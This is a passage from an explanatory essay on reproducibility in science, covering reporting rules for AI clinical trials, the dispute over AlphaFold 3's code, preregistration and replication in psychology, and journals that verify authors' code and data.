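Clinical trials of AI also have their own reporting guidelines, both published in 2020. SPIRIT-AI covers the trial plan and CONSORT-AI covers the finished report. Under both, investigators should identify the software version, explain how they chose the images or other inputs and handled poor-quality ones, describe how staff used the output, and analyse the system's errors. They need to report the version because a company can update its software after the trial, and the results may not hold for the new one. Under CONSORT-AI, investigators should also state whether and how others can obtain the system or its code, but they can answer that it isn't available, as they can in the data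 availability statements in medical journals.

A trial can therefore show that a system works in practice even if its code is secret. In that respect it gives patients better evidence than open code would, because rerunning Google's program on the same old mammograms could not have shown what happens when radiologists rely on it. But the Swedish trial took years and tested one product in one country's screening programme. Patient trials also do not suit models that researchers use in the laboratory, such as AlphaFold 3.

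### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind developed it with its spin-off Isomorphic Labs, which uses it to look for new medicines. *Nature* published the paper, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), on 8 May 2024. The developers had released the code and model for the previous version, AlphaFold 2, but this time they gave researchers only a website for non-commercial use and pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer cannot run.

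Within days, ten scientists wrote a protest letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues). One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The website allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not test one of the paper's central claims. The scientists estimated that it would take months to turn the pseudocode into a working program. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. The signers included Haibe-Kains and at least three others who had signed the critique of Google's breast-screening paper.

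*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in a statement to Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). She said that the journal's policy allowed exceptions, and that editors considered many factors, including biosecurity (the risk that someone might use the research to make a biological weapon) and ethical problems. In such cases, she said, the journal worked with authors on alternatives such as giving reviewers pseudocode. The company had given a more commercial explanation, saying that the website balanced access for researchers against its business interests, according to a *Nature* news story reposted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

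Biosecurity could justify keeping a program from the public, but it hardly explains withholding it from a reviewer, who could have examined it in confidence. A better defence of the exception, which one reader made in a comment under the Retraction Watch story, is that a company required to release its code might publish nothing. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* counters that the company could have posted a preprint or a blog post until it was ready to release everything. Other scientists would still have learned of the advance, and *Nature* would not have published claims that its own reviewer could not test.

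After more than 500 people signed the letter, the developers promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They published the code on 11 November 2024 and let academics apply for the weights (The Decoder, *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*, 2024). The code's licence at first ruled out commercial use, and still did when Elofsson described the software in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (2025). Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* software page now lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

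The weights remain under much tighter terms. On the *AlphaFold 3* request form, Google DeepMind offers them only to non-commercial organisations and reserves the right to refuse anyone. Users may publish the model's predictions, but they may not train a similar model on them, pass the weights to other organisations, or use the weights in research on behalf of a company. Reviewing each request could help Google DeepMind screen out dangerous users, but the bans on commercial work and on training similar models mainly protect its business.

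The release lets academics check the model's predictions on new proteins, which was the protesters' most urgent demand. They still cannot repeat the training, because the published code only runs the finished model. The release would also fail to meet the bronze standard that computational biologists proposed for machine learning, which requires the trained model to be public.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold largely on structures from the PDB, which crystallographers had to deposit to publish their papers. Anyone may use those structures for any purpose, including commercial ones, so the company broke no rule by restricting a model built from them. The open archive also helps the company's critics. By the end of May 2024 Mohammed AlQuraishi's group had begun to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode, according to GEN, and it could download the same protein structures Google DeepMind had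 used. Researchers who wanted to rebuild the breast-screening model had no comparable archive of mammograms.

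## Preregistration and Registered Reports in psychology

A public archive doesn't show how many analyses a researcher tried before choosing one to publish. Psychologists confronted that problem in the early 2010s, mainly by having researchers write down a plan before seeing any data.

### How psychologists came to doubt their results

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used computer simulations and two experiments to show how easily researchers can find statistically significant evidence for a false claim. A forum post, *Using degrees of freedom to change the past for fun and profit*, reprints the write-up of one experiment, in which twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or "Kalimba", then gave their dates of birth and their fathers' ages. After a statistical adjustment for father's age, the students who had heard the Beatles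 were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 threshold).

"False-Positive Psychology" (2011) reports an experiment in which listening to a song appeared to make people younger. Although this is impossible, the initial write-up of the experiment reads like any other psychology paper. Readers cannot tell from it whether the team had tried other songs, asked other questions or made other adjustments. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Each choice is defensible, but researchers can vary them until they get the result they want. One such choice is when to stop collecting data. If researchers test for significance after each of five equal batches of participants, and stop as soon as they find it, their chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

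Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as the remedy, with six requirements for authors and four guidelines for reviewers. Some questionable practices were common among psychologists. Ellis (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, cites a survey that asked 2,155 psychologists about ten such practices and found that the share who admitted to each ranged from 0.6% to 63.4%.

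In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where it could get them and samples large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effects. It found statistically significant results in 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the original studies, and the effects were on average half their original size. The project did more than any other to persuade psychologists that their field had a replication crisis.

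Its 36% is at the low end for such projects. In Ellis's table of six, 43% of positive findings were significant again in cancer biology, 61% in economics and 62% in social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Two other psychology projects reached 54% and 80%, though the second covered only 15 effects. Many well-known findings, in psychology and in other fields, were evidently weaker than they had looked.

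### Two ways of committing to a plan

To preregister a study, researchers write down their hypotheses, what they will measure and how, how many people they will recruit, whom they will exclude and which analysis they will run. Before collecting data, they upload this plan to a registry such as the Open Science Framework, run by the Center for Open Science. The registry dates and locks the plan, which the researchers may keep private for a while. In the paper, they report everything they planned to report, label any other analyses as exploratory and explain any departures from the plan. They also link to the plan so that readers can compare it with the paper.

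For a Registered Report, authors submit the introduction and methods to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers can object to the design while the authors can still change it, and the editor then either rejects the study or accepts it in principle. Acceptance in principle is a promise to publish whatever the result, provided the authors carry out the study as agreed. The authors then collect their data and submit the full paper for a second review, which covers whether they kept to the plan and whether their conclusions follow from the results.

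Preregistration and Registered Reports both restrict researcher degrees of freedom, but only Registered Reports address publication bias. The journal accepts a Registered Report before the results are known, so the editor can't reject it for a null result, and the researchers have little reason to leave a disappointing result unwritten. A study that is only preregistered can still go unpublished. Its plan stays in the registry, but psychology has no equivalent of the laws that require sponsors of clinical trials to post their results. Reviewers of a Registered Report are also responsible for comparing the finished paper with the plan.

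### Rewards instead of rules

Psychology had no equivalent of the medical editors' joint refusal to publish unregistered trials, so preregistration was mostly voluntary. In 2021, *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* noted that registration was compulsory in medicine but still not widespread in psychology. A universal rule would also be harder to write for psychology, because preregistration is better suited to testing hypotheses than to generating them.

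Some researchers also feared that a fixed plan would produce dull papers that journals would not want. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) found little sign of this. Preregistered studies spent 258 days in review, about the same as similar studies that weren't preregistered (269 days), and were cited slightly more often. They also appeared in journals with higher impact factors, which may explain the extra citations. But the comparison included only published papers, so it can't show how many preregistered studies journals rejected.

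To encourage preregistration, the Center for Open Science designed a badge that journals could print on preregistered papers. *Psychological Science* published its first paper with the badge in February 2015. In 2017 and 2018 the Center also ran the Preregistration Challenge, which paid researchers $1,000 for publishing a preregistered study. Other journals, such as *Cortex*, introduced Registered Reports. Funders have paid for some of the research that tests these reforms. DARPA, the US defence research agency, financed the SCORE programme, and the European Research Council supported van den Akker's work.

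The preregistration badge at *Psychological Science* was easy to earn. Authors filled in a form stating that a permanent plan existed online, with space to disclose any deviations, and nobody reviewed the plan itself (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021, *Comparing dream to reality*).

Because preregistration is voluntary, many studies still don't use it. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* reviewed 515 studies that looked for links between the brain and psychological traits, and only 26 (5%) mentioned a preregistration.

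### Whether registered studies report fewer successes

Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers, looking at the first hypothesis explicitly tested in each paper. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

An unbiased literature would probably not reach a success rate of 96%. Even if every hypothesis were true, tests with 80% power would succeed only 80% of the time. If half the hypotheses were true, the success rate would be 42.5%, the average of 80% for the true half and 5% for the false half. That is close to the figure for Registered Reports, but the match depends on the numbers assumed here, and Scheel and colleagues also counted partial support as support.

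Bias probably explains only part of the gap. Authors may also choose the format to test claims they already doubt, including other people's. *Registered Reports*, an article advocating the format, presented it as a partial solution to the lack of incentives for replications and negative results. If authors used it that way, Registered Reports would contain more negative results even with no difference in honesty.

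Van den Akker and colleagues excluded Registered Reports so they could study preregistration without advance review. They matched each of 193 preregistered studies that had earned a preregistration badge or a Preregistration Challenge prize with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group but found no difference.

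| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

The table fits the idea that advance acceptance matters more than the plan, but the studies also counted results differently. Scheel and colleagues looked at one hypothesis per paper. Van den Akker and colleagues counted only results that matched a planned hypothesis in the preregistered studies, but in the ordinary studies they counted every result except checks and those labelled exploratory. Many of those were probably side results, which authors have less reason to push towards significance. Including them would lower the ordinary papers' success rate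 and could hide a real difference. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 99% confidence interval that includes both a fall in the success rate from 68% to about 55% and a rise to 79% under preregistration.

Other evidence suggests that preregistration alone may have some effect. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median effect (measured as a correlation) of 0.16 in preregistered papers and 0.36 in the rest. The average was 0.18 for 16 Registered Reports and 0.22 for 73 other preregistered studies, so the small effects did not come only from the stricter format. However, these papers were not matched by topic, and when van den Akker and colleagues did match papers, they found a much smaller gap that was not statistically significant. In the brain studies from 2024, 21 of the 26 preregistered ones (81%) reported a significant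 link, compared with 97% of the others, but 26 studies is a small sample.

Parapsychology is an unusual test of Registered Reports because most scientists think it has no effects to find, so they would expect a sound procedure to produce mostly null results. A parapsychology journal used an early form of the format long before mainstream psychologists did. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reports that papers published this way contained fewer significant results than conventional ones.

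The clearest benefit of ordinary preregistration so far is larger samples. Van den Akker and colleagues found that 55% of preregistered studies used a power analysis to calculate how many participants they needed, compared with 23% of other studies. The median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others. Many registration templates ask for a power analysis, which may have prompted researchers to do one, but careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister.

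### Plans that authors did not follow

Preregistration may have had little effect on results partly because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen and colleagues examined all 23 papers that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. These papers had 38 plans, 11 of which could not be checked. In four cases it was unclear which document was the final plan, and the other seven plans lacked basic details such as the analysis or the sample size.

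Two researchers compared each of the remaining 27 plans with the published study on six points, including the hypotheses, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the analysis. Where a plan was vague but compatible with the paper, they gave the authors the benefit of the doubt. They sent the authors their assessments and corrected some of them. Two studies followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that the authors had not fully disclosed. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the exclusion rules.

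Many of these changes were small, and neither this audit nor the COMPare audit of medical trials measured whether changes favoured the authors' hypotheses. Still, choices about analysis and exclusions give researchers the most room to turn a null result into a positive one.

Later audits suggest that these difficulties persisted. *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined 300 studies and found that plans often lacked detail, that undisclosed departures were frequent, and that neither problem had measurably improved over time. More thorough templates produced more usable plans. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites an examination of 459 preregistered psychology studies, of which 52% left out a planned hypothesis and 57% added a new one. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*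 found that only four papers (28% of its sample) had either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

Reviewers seldom check a paper against its preregistration. *The Uptake of Preregistration* also describes a study of 201 preregistered papers in PLOS journals that publish their reviews. Only 18% of the reviewers and editors mentioned the preregistration, and 10% discussed how the paper compared with it.

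In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues concluded from the audit of 300 studies and the matched comparison that preregistration "did not appear to prevent P hacking" (varying an analysis until it gives a significant result). The matched comparison alone is too imprecise to establish this, but the audits make it more plausible, because a plan can hardly restrict researchers who leave it vague or change it without telling anyone.

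### The retraction of a paper in favour of the reforms

For a time, psychologists seemed to have direct evidence that the reforms worked. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Protzko and colleagues described a six-year project in which four laboratories made 16 new discoveries and replicated one another's. The laboratories used large samples, preregistered their studies and shared their materials openly. The Center for Open Science's *The reforms are working* reported that the replicated effects were on average 97% as large as those in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50% in earlier projects.

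The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In its notice, it gave several reasons, including a misstatement of what the project had set out to test and the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The paper described its main analyses as preregistered, but they were not. Its authors included Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, one of the three authors of *False-Positive Psychology*.

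In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) found that the project was originally planned to test a "decline effect", the idea that merely studying a phenomenon could make it shrink. The data did not support this, and the project team moved most of those results to a supplement and wrote the paper about replicability instead, which medical researchers would call outcome switching.

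The paper also had problems that a correct preregistration would not have fixed. The project had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way, so it could not show that the practices had caused the high rate. The laboratories had run pilot studies before their confirmatory tests, and the 97% would not reflect any shrinkage between the two. Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, reports in the blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that the paper was inconsistent about which of these studies counted as the original discoveries. Before publication, reviewers had asked for more detail about the pilots.

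The retraction removes the best evidence that these practices raise replicability. It doesn't show that they fail to raise it, because nobody found that the replications themselves were flawed. It also shows that readers can use a public plan to catch changes to a study. Bak-Coleman and Devezer could prove that the question had changed because the original plan was still online with its date.

### SCORE's replications

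The largest recent set of replications comes from SCORE. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. The replicators used new data, or existing data the original authors had not used. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance, and the replicators preregistered it. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

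Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) showed a significant effect in the original direction, 98 showed no significant effect, and 24 showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts equally, the success rate is 49.3%. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in an outcome, to one of 0.10, which accounts for 1%.

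The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the 13 definitions of success that Tyner and colleagues applied. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new results and asking whether the combined effect is significant, which is generous because one of the two results was already positive. The lowest comes from asking whether the original effect falls inside the replication's confidence interval. This test is severe, and it counts a replication as a failure even if it finds a much *larger* effect. The 49% or 55% rate is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether an effect exists, while the fall in effect size from 0.25 to 0.10 matters more to one deciding whether an effect is large enough to act on.

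Some of the shrinkage was expected because the team chose only positive claims, which tend to include lucky overestimates. The team's own selection probably added little. When it extracted every result from 200 of the papers, almost 90% were statistically significant, so most of the selection for positive results had probably happened before publication.

These results provide little evidence about whether the reforms work. The first badge at *Psychological Science* appeared in 2015, after most of the period SCORE covers, and the replication study did not compare preregistered papers with others. Success rates did not differ significantly by year of publication, but with about 16 papers a year, the study could have detected only a very large change. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) suggests that newer papers might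 do better thanks to the reforms, a reasonable hope that SCORE did not test.

The replication rate for psychology was 36% in the 2015 project and 49% in SCORE, but the difference is weak evidence of progress. SCORE's figure comes from only 58 psychology papers, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The papers also came from 13 journals instead of three, and the replications that went ahead were those that teams had the time, money and expertise to do. SCORE is more useful as a baseline for a future study that repeats the exercise with papers from the 2020s and records which ones were preregistered.

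### Weak theories and severe tests

Some critics think preregistration addresses the wrong problem. It can stop researchers from changing their hypothesis, but it can't make the hypothesis worth testing. Many psychological theories predict only that one group will score higher than another. With enough participants, almost any two groups differ slightly, so such a prediction has about an even chance of coming true even if the theory is wrong. The larger samples that come with preregistration make these slight differences easier to detect and to publish as support for a theory that may be wrong.

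A bad measure causes a similar problem. If a questionnaire meant to measure anxiety really measures tiredness, researchers can misinterpret both a preregistered study and its replication, even when the results agree perfectly. Tyner and colleagues make the same point about their own successes. The statistician Andrew Gelman, commenting on Jessica's post, worried that reformers had sometimes promoted their methods as a way to get solid science without changing theory or measurement.

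Defenders reply that few of them claimed so much. *The torture of straw men*, an advocate's response to a broader critique by Devezer and others, objects that the critics attacked claims similar to the author's own but not the same. The announcement of the retracted paper shows that some advocates did overstate their case. But preregistration is still worth having even if it solves only one problem, and the better defence is based on what readers can learn from a plan.

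A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Suppose a team reports one significant result from a test with 80% power. If the team committed to that test in advance, a false claim had a 5% chance of passing, and the result multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, as in Nissen and colleagues' model. If the team could have chosen among ten independent outcomes, a false claim had a 40% chance of passing, and the result multiplies the odds by 2.5 at most. Readers need the preregistered plan to tell these cases apart, because the two papers could otherwise look identical.

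The objection about theory does not defeat this argument, because a reader who can see the plan can also see that the prediction was vague and discount the result. Researchers need not follow their plans rigidly, since an unexpected problem can make a change sensible, but they do need to disclose the change. One team in Claesen and colleagues' sample had planned to exclude people who failed a check question, and also dropped four participants who had plainly ignored the instructions. The team disclosed that the second exclusion was not in its plan, and reported that putting the four back did not change any of the results.

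## Economics and political science journals that rerun the analysis

Readers can see from a preregistered plan which analysis a team meant to run, but not whether that analysis produced the published numbers. In the 1980s, economists found that they often could not reproduce published numbers. Their journals responded by asking authors to deposit data and code. When many of the files proved unusable, a few journals in economics and political science began rerunning the analysis themselves before publishing a paper.

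### Archives that nobody checked

The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* was one of the first economics journals to ask authors for their data. For *Replication in Empirical Economics*, Dewald, Thursby and Anderson (1986) spent two years collecting programs and data from the journal's authors and trying to repeat their results. Of the first 54 studies covered by the journal's policy, eight had enough material to attempt this, and the team reproduced four without major problems. They concluded that inadvertent errors were common in published articles. *Replication and scientific standards in economics a decade later* adds that the project showed that it was futile to tell readers to get data and programs from the authors, as medical researchers would also discover.

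An alternative was for journals to keep an archive. *Reproducibility in Management Science* (Fišar, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) summarises several audits of such archives.

| Journal | Papers from | Papers with material to test | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* | 1996–2002 | 62 of 186 | 14 |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis *Review* | 1993–2003 | 125 | 9 |
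| *American Economic Review* | 2006–2008 | 9 | 5 |
| *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* | 2009–2018 | 162 of 303 | 68 fully, 69 partly |

The auditors defined success differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In the first two, most papers had files that did not reproduce the results, which suggests that an unchecked archive may be of little use. The *American Economic Review* introduced a data and code policy in 2004, but only 20 of the 39 papers sampled from the following years had a complete archive.

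Chang and Li (2015), in *Is Economics Research Replicable*, tried to reproduce the main results of 67 macroeconomics papers from 13 well-regarded journals. Six papers used confidential data. For the rest, Chang and Li obtained data and code for 29 of the 35 papers (83%) whose journals required both, and for 11 of the 26 (42%) whose journals did not. They reproduced 22 of the 67 papers (33%) without contacting the authors. With the authors' help, Chang and Li (2018) reproduced 29 of 59 (49%), excluding the six papers with confidential data and two that needed software Chang and Li did not own. These counts imply that 21 of the 30 failures were papers whose data and code they could not obtain.

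Their success rate was about three times as high for journals with a mandate. But six papers under a mandate also had no files, which an editor could have noticed before publication.

### How a journal verifies a paper

The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) began verifying papers in 2015. It contracted the work to the Odum Institute, a social science centre at the University of North Carolina. The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review* and several other leading journals, appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University as its first data editor in 2018, and his laboratory started checking papers in September 2019. The two procedures are similar:

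1. Once the editors have provisionally accepted a paper, the authors submit a replication package containing their data, code and instructions.
2. Someone outside the research team runs the code and compares the output with the paper.
3. The checker reports any problems, and the authors correct the package or the paper and resubmit it.
4. When the results match, the journal publishes the paper and the package.

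The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires authors to provide the programs that turned the raw data into the dataset they analysed, as well as those that produced the results. Ideally, the code should recreate every table and figure with very little human intervention. The data-preparation code matters because many mistakes can happen at that stage. Fišar and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 203 economics papers from 2016 that used no restricted data. The researchers succeeded for 37% of the papers, but for only 14% when they started from the raw data.

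AJPS's *Guidelines for Accepted Articles* require materials sufficient to reproduce all the analytic results in the text and in the supporting materials. The journal has also verified qualitative research, for which authors may have to supply interview transcripts.

Analyses of confidential data can still be verified, though it is harder. The AEA publishes a paper only if people other than its authors can access the data. That access need not be free or immediate, so a paper can use tax records that other researchers have to apply for. Authors must submit their code even if they cannot submit the raw data. Under the AEA's protocol for third-party verification, someone with permission to use the data can run the code where the data are held.

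AJPS's *Passing Verification with Flying Colors* (2019), written after nearly five years of checking, acknowledges that most papers fail at first. At the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*, which also reviews code, only 4 of 24 packages worked without any changes, according to Fišar and colleagues. A first failure doesn't usually prevent publication. The Odum Institute would normally go back and forth with the authors until the results reproduced, as Science Editor (2019) reported. One advantage of checking before publication is that authors still have a strong reason to respond.

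### What verification costs

At AJPS, verification added a median of 53 days to publication, according to an article in Inside Higher Ed. The first report took a median of 20 days, and authors spent much of the remaining time revising their files. Verifying each manuscript and preparing its materials for release took an average of eight hours' work. The volunteers who tested packages for Fišar and colleagues averaged about eight and a half hours per report, although half of them needed four hours or less.

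The AEA's laboratory now handles about 400 articles a year. At eight hours each, that would take 3,200 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs, before counting training and management. The AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing* reports that the laboratory has received about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, an average of 1.6 per manuscript. Undergraduates do almost all the checking after about 20 hours of training, and 201 have taken part so far. Checkers therefore don't need to be experts on a paper's subject, which keeps the cost down but limits the check mostly to whether the code produces the published numbers.

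The AEA pays the students, and Cornell contributes tuition waivers and computing time. Vilhuber expects the association to cut the budget. Smaller journals may struggle to pay even the present cost, and most do less. Fišar and colleagues found that 17 of the top 25 economics journals required authors to share data and code in 2023, but only six had an editor responsible for that material.

### Management Science before and after its policy

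The best evidence that a mandate makes papers easier to reproduce comes from *Management Science*, a leading business journal. Before 2019 it encouraged authors to share their data. It required data and code before publication for papers submitted from June 2019, with exceptions for licensed, proprietary and confidential data. Volunteer editors check that each package of data and code is complete and try to run the code, but they do not compare the output with the paper.

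Fišar and colleagues recruited more than 700 researchers to make that comparison for papers accepted before and after the change. They used only the materials provided and did not contact the authors. They counted a paper as largely reproduced if any differences were small and did not change its conclusions.

| Papers | Number | Fully or largely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Before the policy, all | 332 | 6.6% |
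| Before the policy, with a voluntary package | 40 | 55% |
| Under the policy, all assessed | 419 | 67.5% |
| Under the policy, with data and software available to the checker | 297 | 95.3% |

Most of the rise from 6.6% to 67.5% happened because more authors provided packages. Only 12% had done so when it was voluntary. Fišar and colleagues searched authors' websites and public archives for the materials behind 50 of the earlier papers without packages, and found none.

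The policy's effect on the quality of packages is less certain. Among papers with a package, the success rate rose from 55% to 67.5%, which could be due to chance. But the earlier authors had provided their packages voluntarily, more than half of them worked in behavioural economics, and none worked in finance, where data are often proprietary. Among papers whose data and software the checkers could use, the rate rose from 76% to 95%, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

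These figures depend only a little on which checker's report is used. When two people tested the same paper, Fišar and colleagues used the more favourable report, because they thought a checker was unlikely to arrive at the published numbers by accident. Using the less favourable report lowers the 95.3% to 91.4%.

The study had no comparison journal, and Fišar and colleagues warn that it can't establish cause. Authors may have become more willing to share for other reasons, and older code is more likely to break as software changes. But a gradual change in attitudes could hardly explain most of the jump in papers with packages from 12% to 100%. It is much less clear how much the policy improved the packages themselves, since newer software or better habits could also have improved them.

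Lack of access to data contributed to 88% of the failures under the policy. Only six of the papers that failed (4%) did so mainly because the code gave different results. Laboratory and online experiments all came with their data, whereas many studies of companies used data from subscription databases or under confidentiality agreements. The journal encourages authors who can't share data to provide log files, which record what the code produced on their own computers. Readers can compare the log with the paper, but they still have to trust the authors about the input data.

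Fišar and colleagues suggest that database companies could give journals access to their data for checking, or that authors could share restricted data only with the data editor or an outside agency. Either would be better than a log, because someone independent would run the code.

### Whether the rerun adds much to a deposit rule

Political science journals introduced compulsory deposit and verification at different times, which offers a way to examine whether a full rerun is necessary if 95% of usable packages work at a journal that doesn't check the results. AJPS made deposit compulsory in 2012 and added verification in 2015. The *Journal of Politics* required deposit from 2015 but started verifying papers only around 2021. The *American Political Science Review* tightened its rules in 2016 and now also reproduces tables and figures before publication.

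Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, sampled 384 quantitative papers published in the three journals between 2010 and 2025 and used an AI system to run the papers' code. They counted a paper as fully reproducible if every coefficient in its main regression tables matched the published value when rounded to the same number of decimal places. After weighting the sample to represent all 3,464 such papers, they estimated that the fully reproducible share rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted their transparency rules to 79.8% afterwards.

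Xu and Yang attribute the increase to compulsory archiving and especially to verification, but their breakdown suggests that archiving matters at least as much. Of the 251 papers with accessible packages, 237 (94.4%) reproduced fully. The other 133 papers, which make up 90% of all the failures, had no accessible package, a problem an editor can find without running any code.

Verification is still useful, because some of those 251 packages worked only after a journal's checkers had sent them back for repair. The test also left out figures, descriptive tables and standard errors (which measure the uncertainty of an estimate), whereas AJPS requires authors to provide materials for all their results. Part of the rise could also come from a general improvement in political scientists' habits, since the three journals changed their rules within about a year of one another.

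The evidence best supports requiring both data and code and having an editor confirm that both were submitted. A full rerun then catches the remaining errors and takes about a day's work per paper. That seems reasonable for a journal whose papers influence policy, but a journal that can't spare the time can still get most of the benefit from the simpler check.

Shared data are much less useful without the code. The review *The academic impact of Open Science* describes tests of 35 articles from a journal with a data-sharing policy. Researchers reproduced 11 articles unaided and another 11 with the authors' help. The other 13 each had at least one value that the researchers could not reproduce. The review also cites a study in which data-sharing policies brought limited gains in reproducibility, which rose greatly when authors also shared their code.

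### SCORE's wider sample

Economics and political science have unusually strict journals, so their success rates are a poor guide to other fields. SCORE's *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* also covers journals in psychology, education and sociology. Authors made their data available for 144 papers, and the SCORE team rebuilt the data for another 38 from the original sources. The team tested 143 of these 182 datasets.

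The team approximately reproduced 73.5% of the papers it tested. A paper counted if the new effect was within 15% of the original effect or the new p-value was within 0.05 of the original p-value. The p-value allowance is generous, since a result could go from 0.04 to 0.08, no longer be significant, and still count as reproduced. Among papers with both data and code, 91% reproduced at least approximately, according to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced*.

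Only a minority of the papers were tested. If the results from the 39 untested datasets had been reproducible at the same rate as those from the tested ones, outsiders could have approximately reproduced about 22% of the 600 papers. Missing data would have been the main obstacle for the rest, as it was at *Management Science*.

Papers were more reproducible if they appeared in journals that required data sharing, were newer, or were in economics or political science. These factors overlap, because journals in those two fields are more likely to require data sharing and more journals adopted the requirement over time. Economists and political scientists may also be more used to writing code that others can run, regardless of their journal's policy. Within a field, authors with messy files may avoid journals that require sharing. The difference between journals therefore probably overstates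 how much a mandate would improve reproducibility at a journal in another field.

WesternU calls its analysis of journal policies exploratory and says the causal question needs more research. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, another review, found only 15 studies that directly tested whether an open science intervention improved reproducibility or replicability. Two of these tested whether journal policies made results reproduce without discrepancies.

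Even so, the share of journals in SCORE's sample that require data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025. Repeating the study with recent papers from the journals that adopted mandates and from those that did not would give a much better estimate of the mandates' effect.

### Reanalysis by the Institute for Replication

Code can run without crashing and still contain a mistake. If a program drops the wrong people from a survey, every rerun will drop the same people and produce the same wrong number. To find such an error, someone has to read the code and compare it with the method described in the paper.

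The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers founded by the economist Abel Brodeur, organises teams to rerun published analyses and test whether the results survive other reasonable analyses. In a 2025 experiment on finding coding errors, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that human-only teams caught more major errors than teams using the AI models of the time.

The Institute's largest published study, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026), examined 110 articles from leading journals that required data and code. Teams reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. When they changed the analysis, 72% of the statistically significant estimates remained significant and in the same direction. The median effect in the reanalyses was 99% of the original size.

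The 72% and the 99% are compatible because an estimate that was only just significant can lose significance even if its size hardly changes. Some effects could also have shrunk a great deal while others grew, leaving the median almost unchanged. Together, the figures indicate that these papers did not systematically exaggerate their effects relative to other analyses of the same data, but that more than a quarter of their significant findings depended on particular choices in the original analysis.

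SCORE's robustness study had less favourable results, with only about a third of reanalyses coming close to the original effect. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. Analysts who choose their own approach will probably get results further from the original than a team checking variations on the original analysis. SCORE also covered a wider range of fields, and not all the journals it sampled required data and code.

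More experienced teams in the Institute's study found lower robustness, perhaps because they knew where to look for weaknesses or chose more demanding tests. Robustness did not correlate with whether the data were available. Sharing data lets other people check whether a result is robust, but doesn't make it more robust.

### Analyses that never reach the package

A successful rerun confirms the computation but, like shared code, can't show what the researchers tried and left out. A team that measures twenty outcomes and submits data and code only for the one that improved will pass verification. A successful rerun also doesn't mean that the finding would hold with new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, only about half of the claims did.

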